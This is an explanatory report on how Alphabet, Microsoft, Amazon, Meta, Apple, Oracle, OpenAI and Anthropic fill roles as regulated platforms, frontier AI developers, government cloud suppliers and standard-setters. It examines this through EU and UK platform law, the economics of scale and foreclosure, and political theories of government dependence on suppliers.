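# Large technology firms as regulated platforms, frontier AI developers, government cloud suppliers and standard-setters

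## Which firms fill which roles

The large technology firms are Alphabet (the parent company of Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta (the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp) and Microsoft. Competition authorities regulate them as online platforms, while ministries, hospitals and armies rent computing power from some of them. Several also train advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models or own shares in companies that do, and their engineers help write the technical standards that AI law relies on. Three other American companies fill some of these roles. Oracle is an older database company that now rents out computing power on a large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic make the AI systems ChatGPT and Claude, and neither started as a platform business.

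Much of the debate about these firms stems from a worry that a government may hesitate to constrain a company it cannot do without. People disagree about whether governments do hesitate. It helps to start with which roles each firm fills.

### The four roles

A regulated platform is an online service that has special legal duties because of its size or position. A typical example is an app store, whose operator sets the terms for dealings between software developers and phone owners. Data protection and consumer law apply to every business, but platform regulation adds duties for a handful of very large ones.

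A frontier developer trains frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Each model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next fragment of a text and the developer adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of fragments. Later stages reward the model for answers that people prefer and for tasks it completes correctly. Training takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, and serving the finished model to users requires more chips. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) lists the requirements for this work as processors, cloud infrastructure, data, skilled labour, electricity, water and a way of reaching users worldwide. A developer can rent the computers,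 as OpenAI and Anthropic do for most of theirs.

A government cloud supplier rents computing, storage and software to public bodies that would otherwise run their own. It builds data centres and uses software to divide each machine into many virtual ones, which customers rent over the internet by the hour or even the second. It also sells databases, security tools, office programs and, increasingly, access to AI models. The largest providers are called hyperscalers. They are chiefly Amazon (through Amazon Web Services, or AWS), Microsoft (through Azure) and Google, though some counts include Meta and Oracle. Leaving a supplier is harder than joining one, a difficulty usually called lock-in. As Marciniak points out, a customer adapts its data, workflows, security processes and staff skills to one supplier, and would have to redo much of that work for another.

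Using an American supplier also makes data subject to American law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their possession, custody or control in response to a valid US legal demand, wherever the data is stored. It also authorises agreements with other countries on direct requests for data, and gives providers a limited right to contest demands that conflict with the law of a country with such an agreement.

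A standard-setter helps to write technical standards, which are documents that set out an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a system for errors or keeping records of its risks. Committees of experts, most of them employed by companies with an interest in the outcome, draft the standards, and national delegations comment and vote. The main international bodies are ISO and IEC, and their European counterparts are CEN and CENELEC. Following a standard is voluntary until a law or contract refers to it. The EU's AI Act refers to harmonised standards, and firms that follow them are legally presumed to comply. Companies also set standards without an official committee. Anthropic published a protocol for connecting AI models to other software in 2024, and its competitors adopted it.

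### The laws on platforms

The most far-reaching platform law is the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), whose main duties have bound companies since March 2024. It covers ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, operating systems, social networks, online marketplaces, virtual assistants and cloud computing. A company that controls an important gateway between businesses and users is a gatekeeper. The law presumes this of a company that passes three tests:

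- annual turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion, with the same core service on offer in at least three member states;
- at least 45 million monthly end users of that service in the EU, and at least 10,000 business users a year;
- user numbers at that level in each of the last three years.

Firms can rebut the presumption. In November 2025, Apple told the European Commission, the EU's executive, that its advertising and maps services had crossed the thresholds but were not important gateways, and the Commission agreed in February 2026. According to the Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), Meta instead removed business users from Facebook Marketplace until fewer than 10,000 remained, and the Commission took the service off the list.

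The Commission can also designate a service that falls below the thresholds if a market investigation shows that it is an important gateway. This qualitative route matters for cloud computing because the thresholds' method of counting users suits app stores better than data centres. The Commission opened investigations of AWS and Azure in November 2025 and reached preliminary findings in favour of designation in June 2026. A final decision was still weeks away at the end of November, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*.

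At the end of 2025 the European Commission counted seven gatekeepers with 23 services. ByteDance (for TikTok) and Booking have one each, and the five large technology firms have the other 21. Gatekeepers must get consent before combining a user's personal data across services, let users take their data elsewhere, open their systems to rival products, and not rank their own services above those of competitors. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches, according to *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* (Pingen, 2026). Actual fines have been far smaller. The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for offering users a choice between full data-sharing and a paid subscription. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million in two decisions. *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (Macfarlanes, 2026) describes these as concerning self-preference in search and restrictions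 on app developers who want to steer customers to offers outside Google's store.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) addresses harm to users and public life, rather than competition, which is the DMA's concern. Its strictest tier applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, regardless of turnover. The Commission had designated 28 such services by the end of August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*. Their operators must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as those to minors, elections and fundamental rights. They must also pay for a yearly outside audit and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

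Britain tailors its rules more to individual firms. A 2024 act lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) give a firm "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026) sets out the test: substantial and entrenched market power, a position of strategic significance, and turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. Designation by itself changes little about how the firm must behave, but it allows the CMA to write conduct requirements for that firm alone, or to investigate further and impose stronger remedies. So far the CMA has designated Google in search, and Google and Apple in mobile platforms. In October 2026 it proposed to add Microsoft for its business software, and the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

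The Microsoft case is unusual because the regulator raised the state's own position as a customer. More than a million British businesses and public bodies use the software, and the CMA argued that governments need to be able to switch and combine suppliers for "resilience and strategic autonomy". The agency thus treated public dependence on a supplier as a reason to regulate it, despite the worry that such dependence makes governments hesitate to regulate. However, this is only a proposal, and in March 2026 the CMA chose to seek voluntary steps from Amazon and Microsoft on cloud services instead of opening the formal investigations that its earlier inquiry had recommended.

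The United States has no equivalent list of regulated platforms. Its main instrument is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids companies from acquiring or maintaining a monopoly through anticompetitive conduct. Enforcement is a slow process because the government has to sue, prove its case and then persuade a judge to order a remedy. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, won a ruling that Google had an illegal monopoly in August 2024, and obtained remedies in September 2025. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and lost in November 2025.

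### AI services under the platform laws

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, announcing the decision in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI must comply with the additional duties by January 2027. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot in this tier and that, by OpenAI's own figures, its search function had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold.

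*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT falls under the EU's Digital Services Act because it can search the web, and that the duties apply to this function. OpenAI has therefore become a regulated platform through a feature of its product, but the designation does not make training frontier models a platform activity.

The Commission has not designated any AI chatbot under the DMA. Many contributors to the law's first review wanted it to cover AI, but the Commission decided in April 2026 to leave the list of core services unchanged, according to *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026). However, the list already includes virtual assistants, and DonanımHaber's *AB, teknoloji devlerinin bulut ve AI hizmetlerini mercek altına aldı* reports that the Commission intends to examine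 whether some AI services fit that category.

The DMA also affects AI through services that are already designated. In July 2026 the Commission specified which Android features Google must open to competing AI assistants, and ordered Google to share search data with rivals, including AI services that have a search function. Google has appealed against both decisions, according to Macfarlanes. If the decisions stand, OpenAI could benefit from the DMA while having duties under the other European platform law.

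### The overlap

The table shows how the eight companies fit the four roles as of early December 2026. The first column includes only formal designations, with the number of services under the DMA in brackets.

| Firm | Regulated platform | Frontier developer | Government cloud supplier | Standard-setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | DMA (8), DSA, UK | Yes (Gemini); stake in Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
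| Microsoft | DMA (2), DSA; UK proposed; Azure under DMA investigation | Own models, not among the strongest; stake in OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | DMA (2), DSA; AWS under DMA investigation | Own models, not among the strongest; stake in Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | DMA (5), DSA | Own models, not among the strongest | No | Yes |
| Apple | DMA (4), DSA, UK | No; builds on Google's Gemini | No | Yes, mainly for devices and the web |
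| Oracle | No | No; rents computing to OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | DSA (ChatGPT's search function) | Yes (GPT) | No; sells access to models | Yes, mainly in industry groups |
| Anthropic | No | Yes (Claude) | No; sells access to models | Yes, mainly in industry groups |

Alphabet alone fills all four roles with its own leading products. Microsoft and Amazon come close, since both are gatekeepers and run clouds for governments, but they rely on companies they have invested in for the strongest models. Meta and Apple are regulated platforms without a government cloud business, and Apple announced in January 2026 that it would base its next models on Google's. Oracle supplies cloud services to governments, but no platform law singles it out. In 2022, Oracle, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each won a share of a US military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

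The overlap looks stronger or weaker depending on what one counts. If only a company's own products matter, the leading models come from three developers, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, are outside the group of large technology firms. If investment and rented computing also count, those two are tied to the hyperscalers, which partly own them and rent them computing. Both counts are useful to a regulator, because the developer decides what a model may do and the cloud provider could cut off its computing.

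The standards column distinguishes the companies least, because all eight take part in some form. A "yes" there is therefore weak evidence of influence. Better evidence would be how many people each company sends, to which committees, and whether the final text follows its drafts.

Size alone does not explain why the same firms hold several of these roles. Booking is a gatekeeper with neither a government cloud nor a frontier model, and Apple, though richer than most of its rivals, has stayed out of both businesses. Holding several roles may also affect what governments choose to regulate. It does not stop them altogether, since the Commission has fined Apple, Google and Meta under the DMA while public bodies across Europe continued to use American clouds. Any effect is more likely to be in rules that governments softened, postponed or never proposed, which are much harder to detect than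 fines.

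## Economic theory: why one firm takes on several roles

Economists explain the combination of roles mainly through costs. A data centre or a trained model costs about the same however many people use it, and several businesses can share it. A firm that already has one such business can therefore add another more cheaply than a newcomer could start it. Money alone does not lead a firm into cloud computing or AI, as Apple and Booking show. The cost explanation accounts well for who owns the computers, but much less well for who makes the best models.

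### Fixed costs

A company has to build a data centre before it can rent out a single machine, and train a model before anyone can use it. Economists call this kind of expense a fixed cost, F. Each unit sold then adds a variable cost, c, such as the electricity for answering one question. For a firm that sells q units:

average cost = F/q + c

As q grows, F/q shrinks and average cost falls towards c. A firm with many customers can therefore undercut a smaller rival and still make money.

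Frontier models fit the formula well. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes a large fixed cost for the first stage of training, a smaller one for adapting the model to each field of use, and a low variable cost for running it. It cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and a threefold yearly rise in spending on computing for frontier systems. Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, but only $2.4 billion of that went on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Most of the rest paid for training and research, which are fixed costs. Developers have to keep paying these costs because a model falls behind within months.

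Rising fixed costs reduce the number of firms that can survive. If customers buy Q units in total at price p, and each unit costs c to supply, then n equal firms with fixed costs of F each can cover those costs only if (p − c)Q is at least nF. When F triples and nothing else changes, the market supports a third as many firms. Korinek and Vipra argue that this increasingly pushes the market towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. They add that the market is growing too, and that nobody knows whether it will grow faster than fixed costs. At Anthropic, at least, revenue has grown faster than computing costs so far, rising 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 while computing costs rose less than fourfold.

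### Sharing costs between uses

Economies of scope exist when one firm can supply two products for less than two specialised firms would spend:

C(q₁, q₂) < C(q₁, 0) + C(0, q₂)

The left side is the cost of making both products together, and the right side is the total cost of making each alone. *Allocable Fixed Inputs as a Cause of Joint Production* gives a version for any number of products and any way of dividing them up.

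The saving comes from inputs that several products share. A firm can use the same chip to answer consumers' questions, train a model or run a ministry's database. Its engineers can reuse one data centre's network and cooling design in the next. Once auditors have accredited its security controls for one public body, others can rely on much of the same evidence.

In this illustrative example, a cloud business needs $6 billion a year for software, chip design, network engineering and accreditation, whatever its size. Each hour of computing on one chip costs another $2 for the chip, the building and the electricity. A hyperscaler has three uses for its cloud, while an entrant has only the government contract.

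| | Hyperscaler | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer platforms | 6 billion hours | None |
| AI models | 4 billion hours | None |
| Government | 2 billion hours | 2 billion hours |
| Fixed cost per hour | $0.50 | $3.00 |
| Variable cost per hour | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Average cost per hour | $2.50 | $5.00 |

Three separate firms with one use each would spend $42 billion in total, compared with the hyperscaler's $30 billion. The hyperscaler's advantage in bidding for the government contract is larger than the gap in average costs, because its other businesses already cover the $6 billion and the contract adds only $2 an hour to its costs. It could bid $3 an hour and earn $2 billion a year, while the entrant would lose $4 billion at that price.

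The hyperscaler's cost advantage depends on how much its uses share. Some governments insist on separate data centres and vetted staff. If only $1 billion of the $6 billion could also serve the government, the contract would cost the hyperscaler $4.50 an hour, not far below the entrant's $5. A firm also doesn't need several uses to reach the lower cost, since an entrant with 12 billion hours of demand for a single product would match the hyperscaler's average of $2.50.

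Economists have rarely measured economies of scope directly, because companies seldom report which costs their products share. Koh and Raval (2025), in *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs*, used a 1970s survey in which the US Federal Trade Commission asked large manufacturers for this information. They estimate that halving the shared inputs would have cut revenue by 3.4% for the average firm with several products, and by 4.0% for firms with ten or more lines of business. Cloud companies probably share more inputs than those manufacturers did, because software costs almost nothing to copy. Still, the estimate is a reason not to assume that sharing inputs is enough to make a firm very large.

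### Paying for capacity before the customers arrive

A cloud provider has to order chips and buildings well before it knows how much it will sell. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its rising revenue per dollar of computing to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. A provider has to turn customers away if it orders too little and pays for idle machines if it orders too much.

A platform business makes this gamble easier. The firm can pay for construction with profits from advertising or office software, so it doesn't have to convince a lender that demand will appear. If outside customers do not come, the firm can use some of the machines for its own search engine or social network. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that these firms also have enough money to absorb losses while they find out which AI products people want.

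Large technology companies also fund other companies' models. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025) reports that large technology companies supplied 33% of the capital that AI firms raised in 2023, and 67% of the funding for start-ups in generative AI, which produces text and images.

Platform firms have a cash advantage, but a firm without a platform can evidently also find backers for a very large investment. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). It still planned to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, and about 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable whether or not it used the capacity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Several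 of Anthropic's backers, though, are the cloud companies that will receive much of this money.

### Investment that returns as revenue

Cloud providers invest in AI developers partly because their products are complements, so customers who use a model more also use more of the computing power that runs it. Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, writes in an essay for INET, a research institute, that the provider can collect a fee for offering the model, charge for the processing power and, if it owns shares in the developer, receive part of the developer's profit.

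The investment can also cost the provider less than it appears to. Suppose a provider invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the provider's cloud. If supplying that computing costs $6 billion, the provider has in effect paid $6 billion for $10 billion of shares. It can also report $10 billion of cloud revenue.

This discount exists only if the machines would otherwise have stood idle. If another customer would have paid the full $10 billion, the provider has given up that sale and in effect paid full price for its shares. Rikap argues that free cloud credits for start-ups cost the providers very little because small projects use a tiny part of the infrastructure. That is plausible for small projects but less so for Anthropic, which says that its customers want more computing than it can get.

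Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and its cloud supplier. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* puts Amazon's investment since 2023 at $13 billion, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) puts it at about $18 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, and must pay the difference if it uses less. Microsoft's deal with Anthropic had a similar ratio of investment to promised spending. In November 2025, Microsoft offered to invest up to $5 billion and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's computing, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*.

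Critics call such deals circular because the same companies put money into Anthropic and take it out again. That seems true of only a small part of the money, because on either estimate Anthropic owes Amazon at least six times what Amazon has invested. Most of it will have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. As both supplier and shareholder, Amazon is also doubly exposed to a collapse in demand for Claude, since it could lose a major customer just as its shares in that customer fell.

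Investment does not necessarily bring formal control. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is capped at 12%, and Mint reports that the shares carry no votes and that Amazon has no board seat. Amazon's influence comes from supplying computing to Anthropic and acting as a sales channel for its services. Anthropic told investors that it would suffer if others "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its access to computing. Sales through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of its revenue from services in the first half of 2026.

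### Vertical integration and foreclosure

All three of those companies also develop models that compete with Claude. Economists call a firm vertically integrated when it works at successive stages of production, in this case computing and models. Integration can benefit customers. Korinek and Vipra note that an integrated firm adds one profit margin instead of two, and does not have to fear that a supplier will raise prices once the firm has committed to it. However, an integrated firm may have a motive to hold back rivals that buy from it.

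*A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006), the standard treatment, defines foreclosure as the use of market power over one good, the bottleneck, to restrict output in another market. The bottleneck must be something competitors cannot cheaply duplicate, such as a harbour, a railway bridge or an operating system.

Chicago School economists long doubted that a monopolist had any reason to drive the firms it supplies out of business. They argued that a supply chain contains only one monopoly profit. By this reasoning, a monopolist in computing could collect all of that profit by charging developers a high price, so it would gain nothing by driving them out.

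Rey and Tirole reply that the monopolist may be unable to collect that profit because it cannot make a believable promise. In an illustrative case, one cloud supplier serves two developers that sell identical products. Each unit of computing costs $2, and the price of the final product is $14 minus the number of units sold.

1. Total profit is highest at six units, which sell for $8 each and bring in $36 after costs. The supplier would like to sell each developer three units for $24 and keep all the profit.
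2. Once one developer has signed, the supplier can gain by secretly selling the other 4.5 units instead of three. The joint profit on that deal rises from $18 to $20.25, but the market price falls to $6.50.
3. The developer that signed first has paid $24 for computing whose output now sells for $19.50.
4. Since both developers can foresee this, neither will pay $24. The supplier ends up selling four units to each, and its profit is $32.

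If the supplier buys one developer and refuses to serve the other, it has no outside customer whose deal it could undermine, so it can earn the full $36. This foreclosure protects a monopoly that the supplier already has.

No cloud provider has such a monopoly, since there are three large providers and several smaller ones. Rey and Tirole also consider this case, where customers can turn to an inferior alternative. The integrated firm may then sell its rivals a limited amount rather than lose their business altogether. Google and Amazon do something close to this when they rent computing to Anthropic. Fear of foreclosure can also drive customers away. Rey and Tirole give this as a reason why AT&T decided in 1995 to split off its equipment business, when the regional telephone companies that bought the equipment were about to become its competitors.

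AI developers have been wary of depending on one cloud provider. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft could use its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider to "strangle" it. The AI Now Institute reports that this exclusivity had ended by 2025 and describes the two companies as mutually dependent. Anthropic buys from all three large cloud providers and has begun to lease its own chips and data centres. An outright refusal to supply therefore looks less threatening than it did. A provider could still give its own models priority when chips are scarce, or use what it knows about a customer's prices. Anthropic told investors that the cloud companies can see some of its commercial terms and might favour their own models.

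Requiring the supplier to treat all customers alike can backfire. In the example, a ban on secret deals would give the supplier the commitment it needed to charge the monopoly price. Rey and Tirole acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the possible benefits of such rules.

### Why a firm sends engineers to standards committees

Rey and Tirole list incompatibility among the tools of foreclosure. A firm can design its product so that competitors' products do not work with it. A technical standard can prevent this, or it can make one firm's design the design that every firm uses. Firms therefore care about what a standard contains as well as whether there is one.

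Compliance costs give them a more ordinary motive. If a standard requires the tests and records that a company already keeps, the company has to change little, while a competitor with different methods must rebuild its procedures. Sending an engineer to a committee costs the same whether the company sells one product or fifty, so a large firm has more to gain from each seat. The average-cost formula also applies to the finished standard. A requirement that costs $12 million a year adds one cent per unit for a firm selling 1.2 billion units, but ten cents for one selling 120 million. A large firm might even accept a demanding standard because it would raise smaller rivals' unit costs by more than its own.

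This reasoning predicts which firms will take part in standard-setting, but those firms may not get the text they want, because other large firms may prefer a different one. A company whose methods resemble an active member's can get the same benefit without taking part. A firm also doesn't need to be large for its standard to spread, as Anthropic's protocol for connecting models to software shows.

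### Will a few firms come to own the models?

Korinek and Vipra ask whether the market for AI models will develop like those for earlier digital platforms, where many firms entered and lost money for years, and only one or two survived. They examine four forces behind that pattern. Economies of scale and scope are at least as strong for models as for platforms. Users' reluctance to switch is strong in both. Network effects are much weaker for models, because a person using ChatGPT gains little when others join. User data can improve a model but is not the main source of better quality. They add that AI developers, unlike platforms, can use their best model to help write the next one, so an early lead may widen.

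Their own evidence at the time, however, showed close competition. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. In comparisons judged by users, the top model had only about a 55% chance of beating the next one on a given request. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models, which is what economists expect when firms with near-identical products compete on price.

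Such prices do not rule out later concentration. If p is close to c, no firm recovers F, and a price war may end only when most firms have left. At least one surviving firm has since opened a wide gap between p and c. By Tom's Hardware's calculation, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Weak competition could explain this margin, but so could a shortage of chips, since a company that cannot serve everyone has no reason to cut prices. In that case, the margin would reflect a scarcity of computing power rather than of good models.

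Gambacorta and Shreeti divide the AI supply chain into chips, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. They find chips and cloud computing highly concentrated. The market for models seems more open to competition, with over 300 available, although a handful of firms make the leading ones. They worry about the presence of large technology firms at every stage. They describe a "cloud-model-data loop", in which control of computing helps a firm build a better model, the model attracts users, and the users generate data for training the next model.

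In *Big techs' AI empire*, by the same two economists, the strength of this loop depends on the quality of a firm's private data, on network effects and on how much each extra piece of data still helps. Korinek and Vipra's findings on network effects and user data suggest that the loop is fairly weak. The record also suggests this. If the loop were strong, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft should all have leading models, because they have plenty of users, data and computers, but only Google's own models are among the strongest.

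There is better evidence that the firms have expanded into more stages of the AI supply chain. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, used a language model to classify the businesses that large listed American AI firms describe in their annual reports. The average firm sold products at two of the chain's five stages in the early 2000s and now does so at three or four. The most valuable firms tend to be the broadest, but this does not show that breadth made them valuable, since rich firms can afford to expand.

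### Diminishing returns and cheap models

The most direct challenge to the idea that spending buys lasting leadership is by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They start from a measured relationship between the computing used in training, C, and the model's average error in predicting text, L:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computing can reduce the error below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in computing cuts the error above that level by about 30%, so each increase removes less error than the one before.

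They then compare a developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Better chips and algorithms make each developer's dollar worth nearly four times as much every year. The big spender pulls ahead at first, but with these figures the gap peaks after a little over three years and then narrows, because the big spender's improvements keep getting smaller while the meek developer's are still large. With an older estimate of the relationship, the gap peaks after about ten years.

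The real-world data only partly support this. Gundlach and colleagues found that the performance of models that users can run at a fixed low price had moved very close to the best available. When they compared models by size, as a rough stand-in for training budget, the gap was constant or growing, but they call this evidence inconclusive. They add that the argument may fail when models learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data, because the models are then no longer approaching a fixed target, human text. Frontier developers now rely heavily on such methods. Small differences in error can also matter a lot in contests, such as one between an attacker and a defender of a computer network.

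Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a simpler way to avoid the fixed cost. CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025) argues that they lower barriers to entry because a company can adapt an existing model instead of training one. It adds that adapting and running models needs less concentrated computing than training, which might help smaller cloud companies compete.

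A firm still has to pay for the original training, and sometimes does so from platform profits. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising. Cheaper models do not necessarily hurt the owners of data centres. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, the AI Now Institute argued that lower prices would increase use enough to keep data centres busy. This forecast could prove wrong, but Anthropic's shortage of computing power in 2026 is consistent with it.

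### Why computing and models differ

Fixed costs, shared uses and cash from platform businesses together largely explain who owns computing capacity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had large computing operations and the money to expand them before the AI boom began. Their investments in AI developers then secured customers for the new capacity. These factors do not fully explain Meta, which has vast data centres but no government cloud, probably because selling to ministries also takes a sales force, support staff and software built for outside customers.

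The same advantages do not explain who leads in AI models. Google had more of them than anyone. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had its own chips, cash and data. Korinek and Vipra write that the rapid rise of language models still caught Google by surprise. OpenAI had bet on these models earlier, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Unlike data centres, know-how moves with people, so a newcomer can hire researchers from the leaders if it pays enough. Competitors can also train their models on the answers of a leader's model, as many people believe DeepSeek did.

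The owners of computing capacity could one day extend their power into the market for models by withholding capacity from independent developers, a practice called foreclosure. So far they have found it more profitable to sell to those developers. As a result, competition between models is fairly open, but a few firms supply most of the computing. A ministry that switches from one developer's model to another's may still pay the same cloud provider, since Microsoft, for example, sells both OpenAI's models and Anthropic's.

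## Political theory: what dependence does to a regulator

A ministry that runs on one company's cloud has a reason to treat that company carefully. Political scientists have long asked whether such dependence changes what governments regulate, starting with factories and banks. They disagree about how the influence would work. A government might fear losing investment or services, give in to lobbying, avoid annoying voters who like the product, or know too little to argue with the firm. The government might also have the upper hand, since companies need customers and only governments can make laws.

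### Power without lobbying

The political scientist Charles Lindblom described the "privileged position of business" in 1977 and developed the idea in a 1982 article, "The Market as Prison". As Farrelly (2007) summarises the argument in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, a government in a market economy cannot order people to invest or hire, so it has to induce them. A reform that makes business less profitable therefore brings its own punishment in unemployment or slow growth. Some voters might like the government to double the minimum wage overnight, but no party would do it, because jobs and capital would leave.

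Structural power is the influence a firm has because the government needs what the firm supplies, whether or not the firm lobbies. Instrumental power comes from deliberate action such as lobbying, funding, hiring and threats.

Jacobin's *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, a reprint of a 1977 essay by the sociologist Fred Block, explains how structural power could work without any plan among business owners. Officials need a healthy economy because it provides tax revenue and because voters turn against governments in a recession. Private investors largely determine how healthy the economy is, so they have a veto. Block traces what happens when a left-wing government wins an election and attempts major reforms:

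1. Speculators expect inflation and sell the country's currency.
2. If the government presses on, inflation rises and capital leaves the country.
3. The government responds with controls on prices, imports and currency exchange.
4. Firms that can no longer set prices or move their money stop investing. Unemployment rises, goods run short and the government loses its support.

Each investor is only protecting their own money. Block thinks lobbying makes officials more receptive to business, but he calls it "the icing on the cake". He says the investors' veto fails in a major war, when the state directs capital itself, and in a depression, when investors have little investment left to withhold. Governments have extended their power most in such periods.

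The theory fits data centres fairly well, because a country that wants them has to attract investors, but it fits cloud services less well. An investor who decides against a new factory gives up only future profit, whereas a cloud provider that cuts off a ministry loses existing revenue and probably breaks a contract. The provider's decision would also be visible, unlike thousands of separate decisions not to invest, though it would cause damage in hours instead of years.

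A bigger problem for the older theory is that businesses often lose political fights. Pepper Culpepper raises this in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (2015) and proposes treating structural power as mutual dependence. In *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (2016), he describes large banks as needing access to the American market as much as the American economy needs them.

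The 2008 bank rescues illustrate the difference this makes. According to LSE's *The economic footprint of its banks helped the US have a better bank bailout than the UK*, HSBC was in a strong position with the British government because it depended relatively little on the British market. No healthy large bank in the United States could credibly defy American regulators, and American taxpayers shared some of the gains from the rescue. Woll (2016) adds that banks did best where they stayed collectively inactive and left the burden of stabilising the economy to governments. Counting lobbying meetings would not have captured this kind of power.

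A small country that rents computing from Microsoft or Amazon provides a tiny share of the company's revenue, so its position is more like Britain's with HSBC. The EU as a whole is a much larger customer, but its member states buy most of their computing separately.

### An illustrative decision rule

A simple rule shows how dependence could stop a government from regulating. The rule and its numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a government adopts a regulation if

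B > C + p × L

where B is the benefit, C is the cost of compliance, p is the chance of losing a service in response, and L is the loss until the government has switched to another supplier. Let B be €500 million, C €200 million and p 5%, with a loss of €20 million for each day without the service.

| | 365 days to switch | 60 days to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if service stops (L) | €7,300 million | €1,200 million |
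| Expected loss (p × L) | €365 million | €60 million |
| Compliance cost plus expected loss | €565 million | €260 million |
| Benefit (B) | €500 million | €500 million |
| Decision | Reject | Adopt |

The regulation is equally good in both columns, but at these figures the government rejects it whenever switching would take more than 300 days. A government that needs a year to switch would accept the regulation only if the chance of withdrawal were no more than about 4%, while one that needs 60 days would accept it at a chance of up to 25%.

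However, 5% may be far too high. Suppose that complying would cost the supplier €100 million a year and that its government contracts bring in €300 million a year in profit. Withdrawal would leave it €200 million a year worse off, even before other customers concluded that it might abandon them too. If p is 0.5%, the expected loss in the slow case falls to €36.5 million and the government should adopt the regulation.

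Milder responses, such as cancelling a data centre, raising prices or delaying a product, are more believable. A 30% chance of a response that costs the country €1.2 billion has an expected cost of €360 million, almost the same as a 5% chance of losing the service for a year. Officials may also give extra weight to a small risk of disaster. Each member of the public gains only a little from a competition rule, while a minister whose hospitals lose their records could be out of office within a week.

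Dependence can also increase B, because a regulation that makes switching easier reduces the government's own exposure to future losses. Britain's competition authority used similar reasoning when it proposed to bring Microsoft's business software under stricter rules.

### Orders from the home state

The supplier's fear of losing revenue is much less reassuring if its own government can order it to stop service. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this problem "weaponised interdependence" in a 2019 article. Networks for payments and data tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their leading example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The United States used SWIFT data to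 trace terrorist financing, and Western sanctions cut Iranian banks off from the system.

Cloud computing gives the home state similar opportunities. The CLOUD Act already covers data held abroad, and sanctions or export controls could require a provider to drop a customer. The company may strongly oppose such an order, because every foreign government would notice. In the decision rule, p therefore combines the chance that the supplier withdraws by choice with the chance that its home state compels it to. The first depends mostly on the supplier's profits and the second on relations between the two governments. Past withdrawals are the best guide to the size of each.

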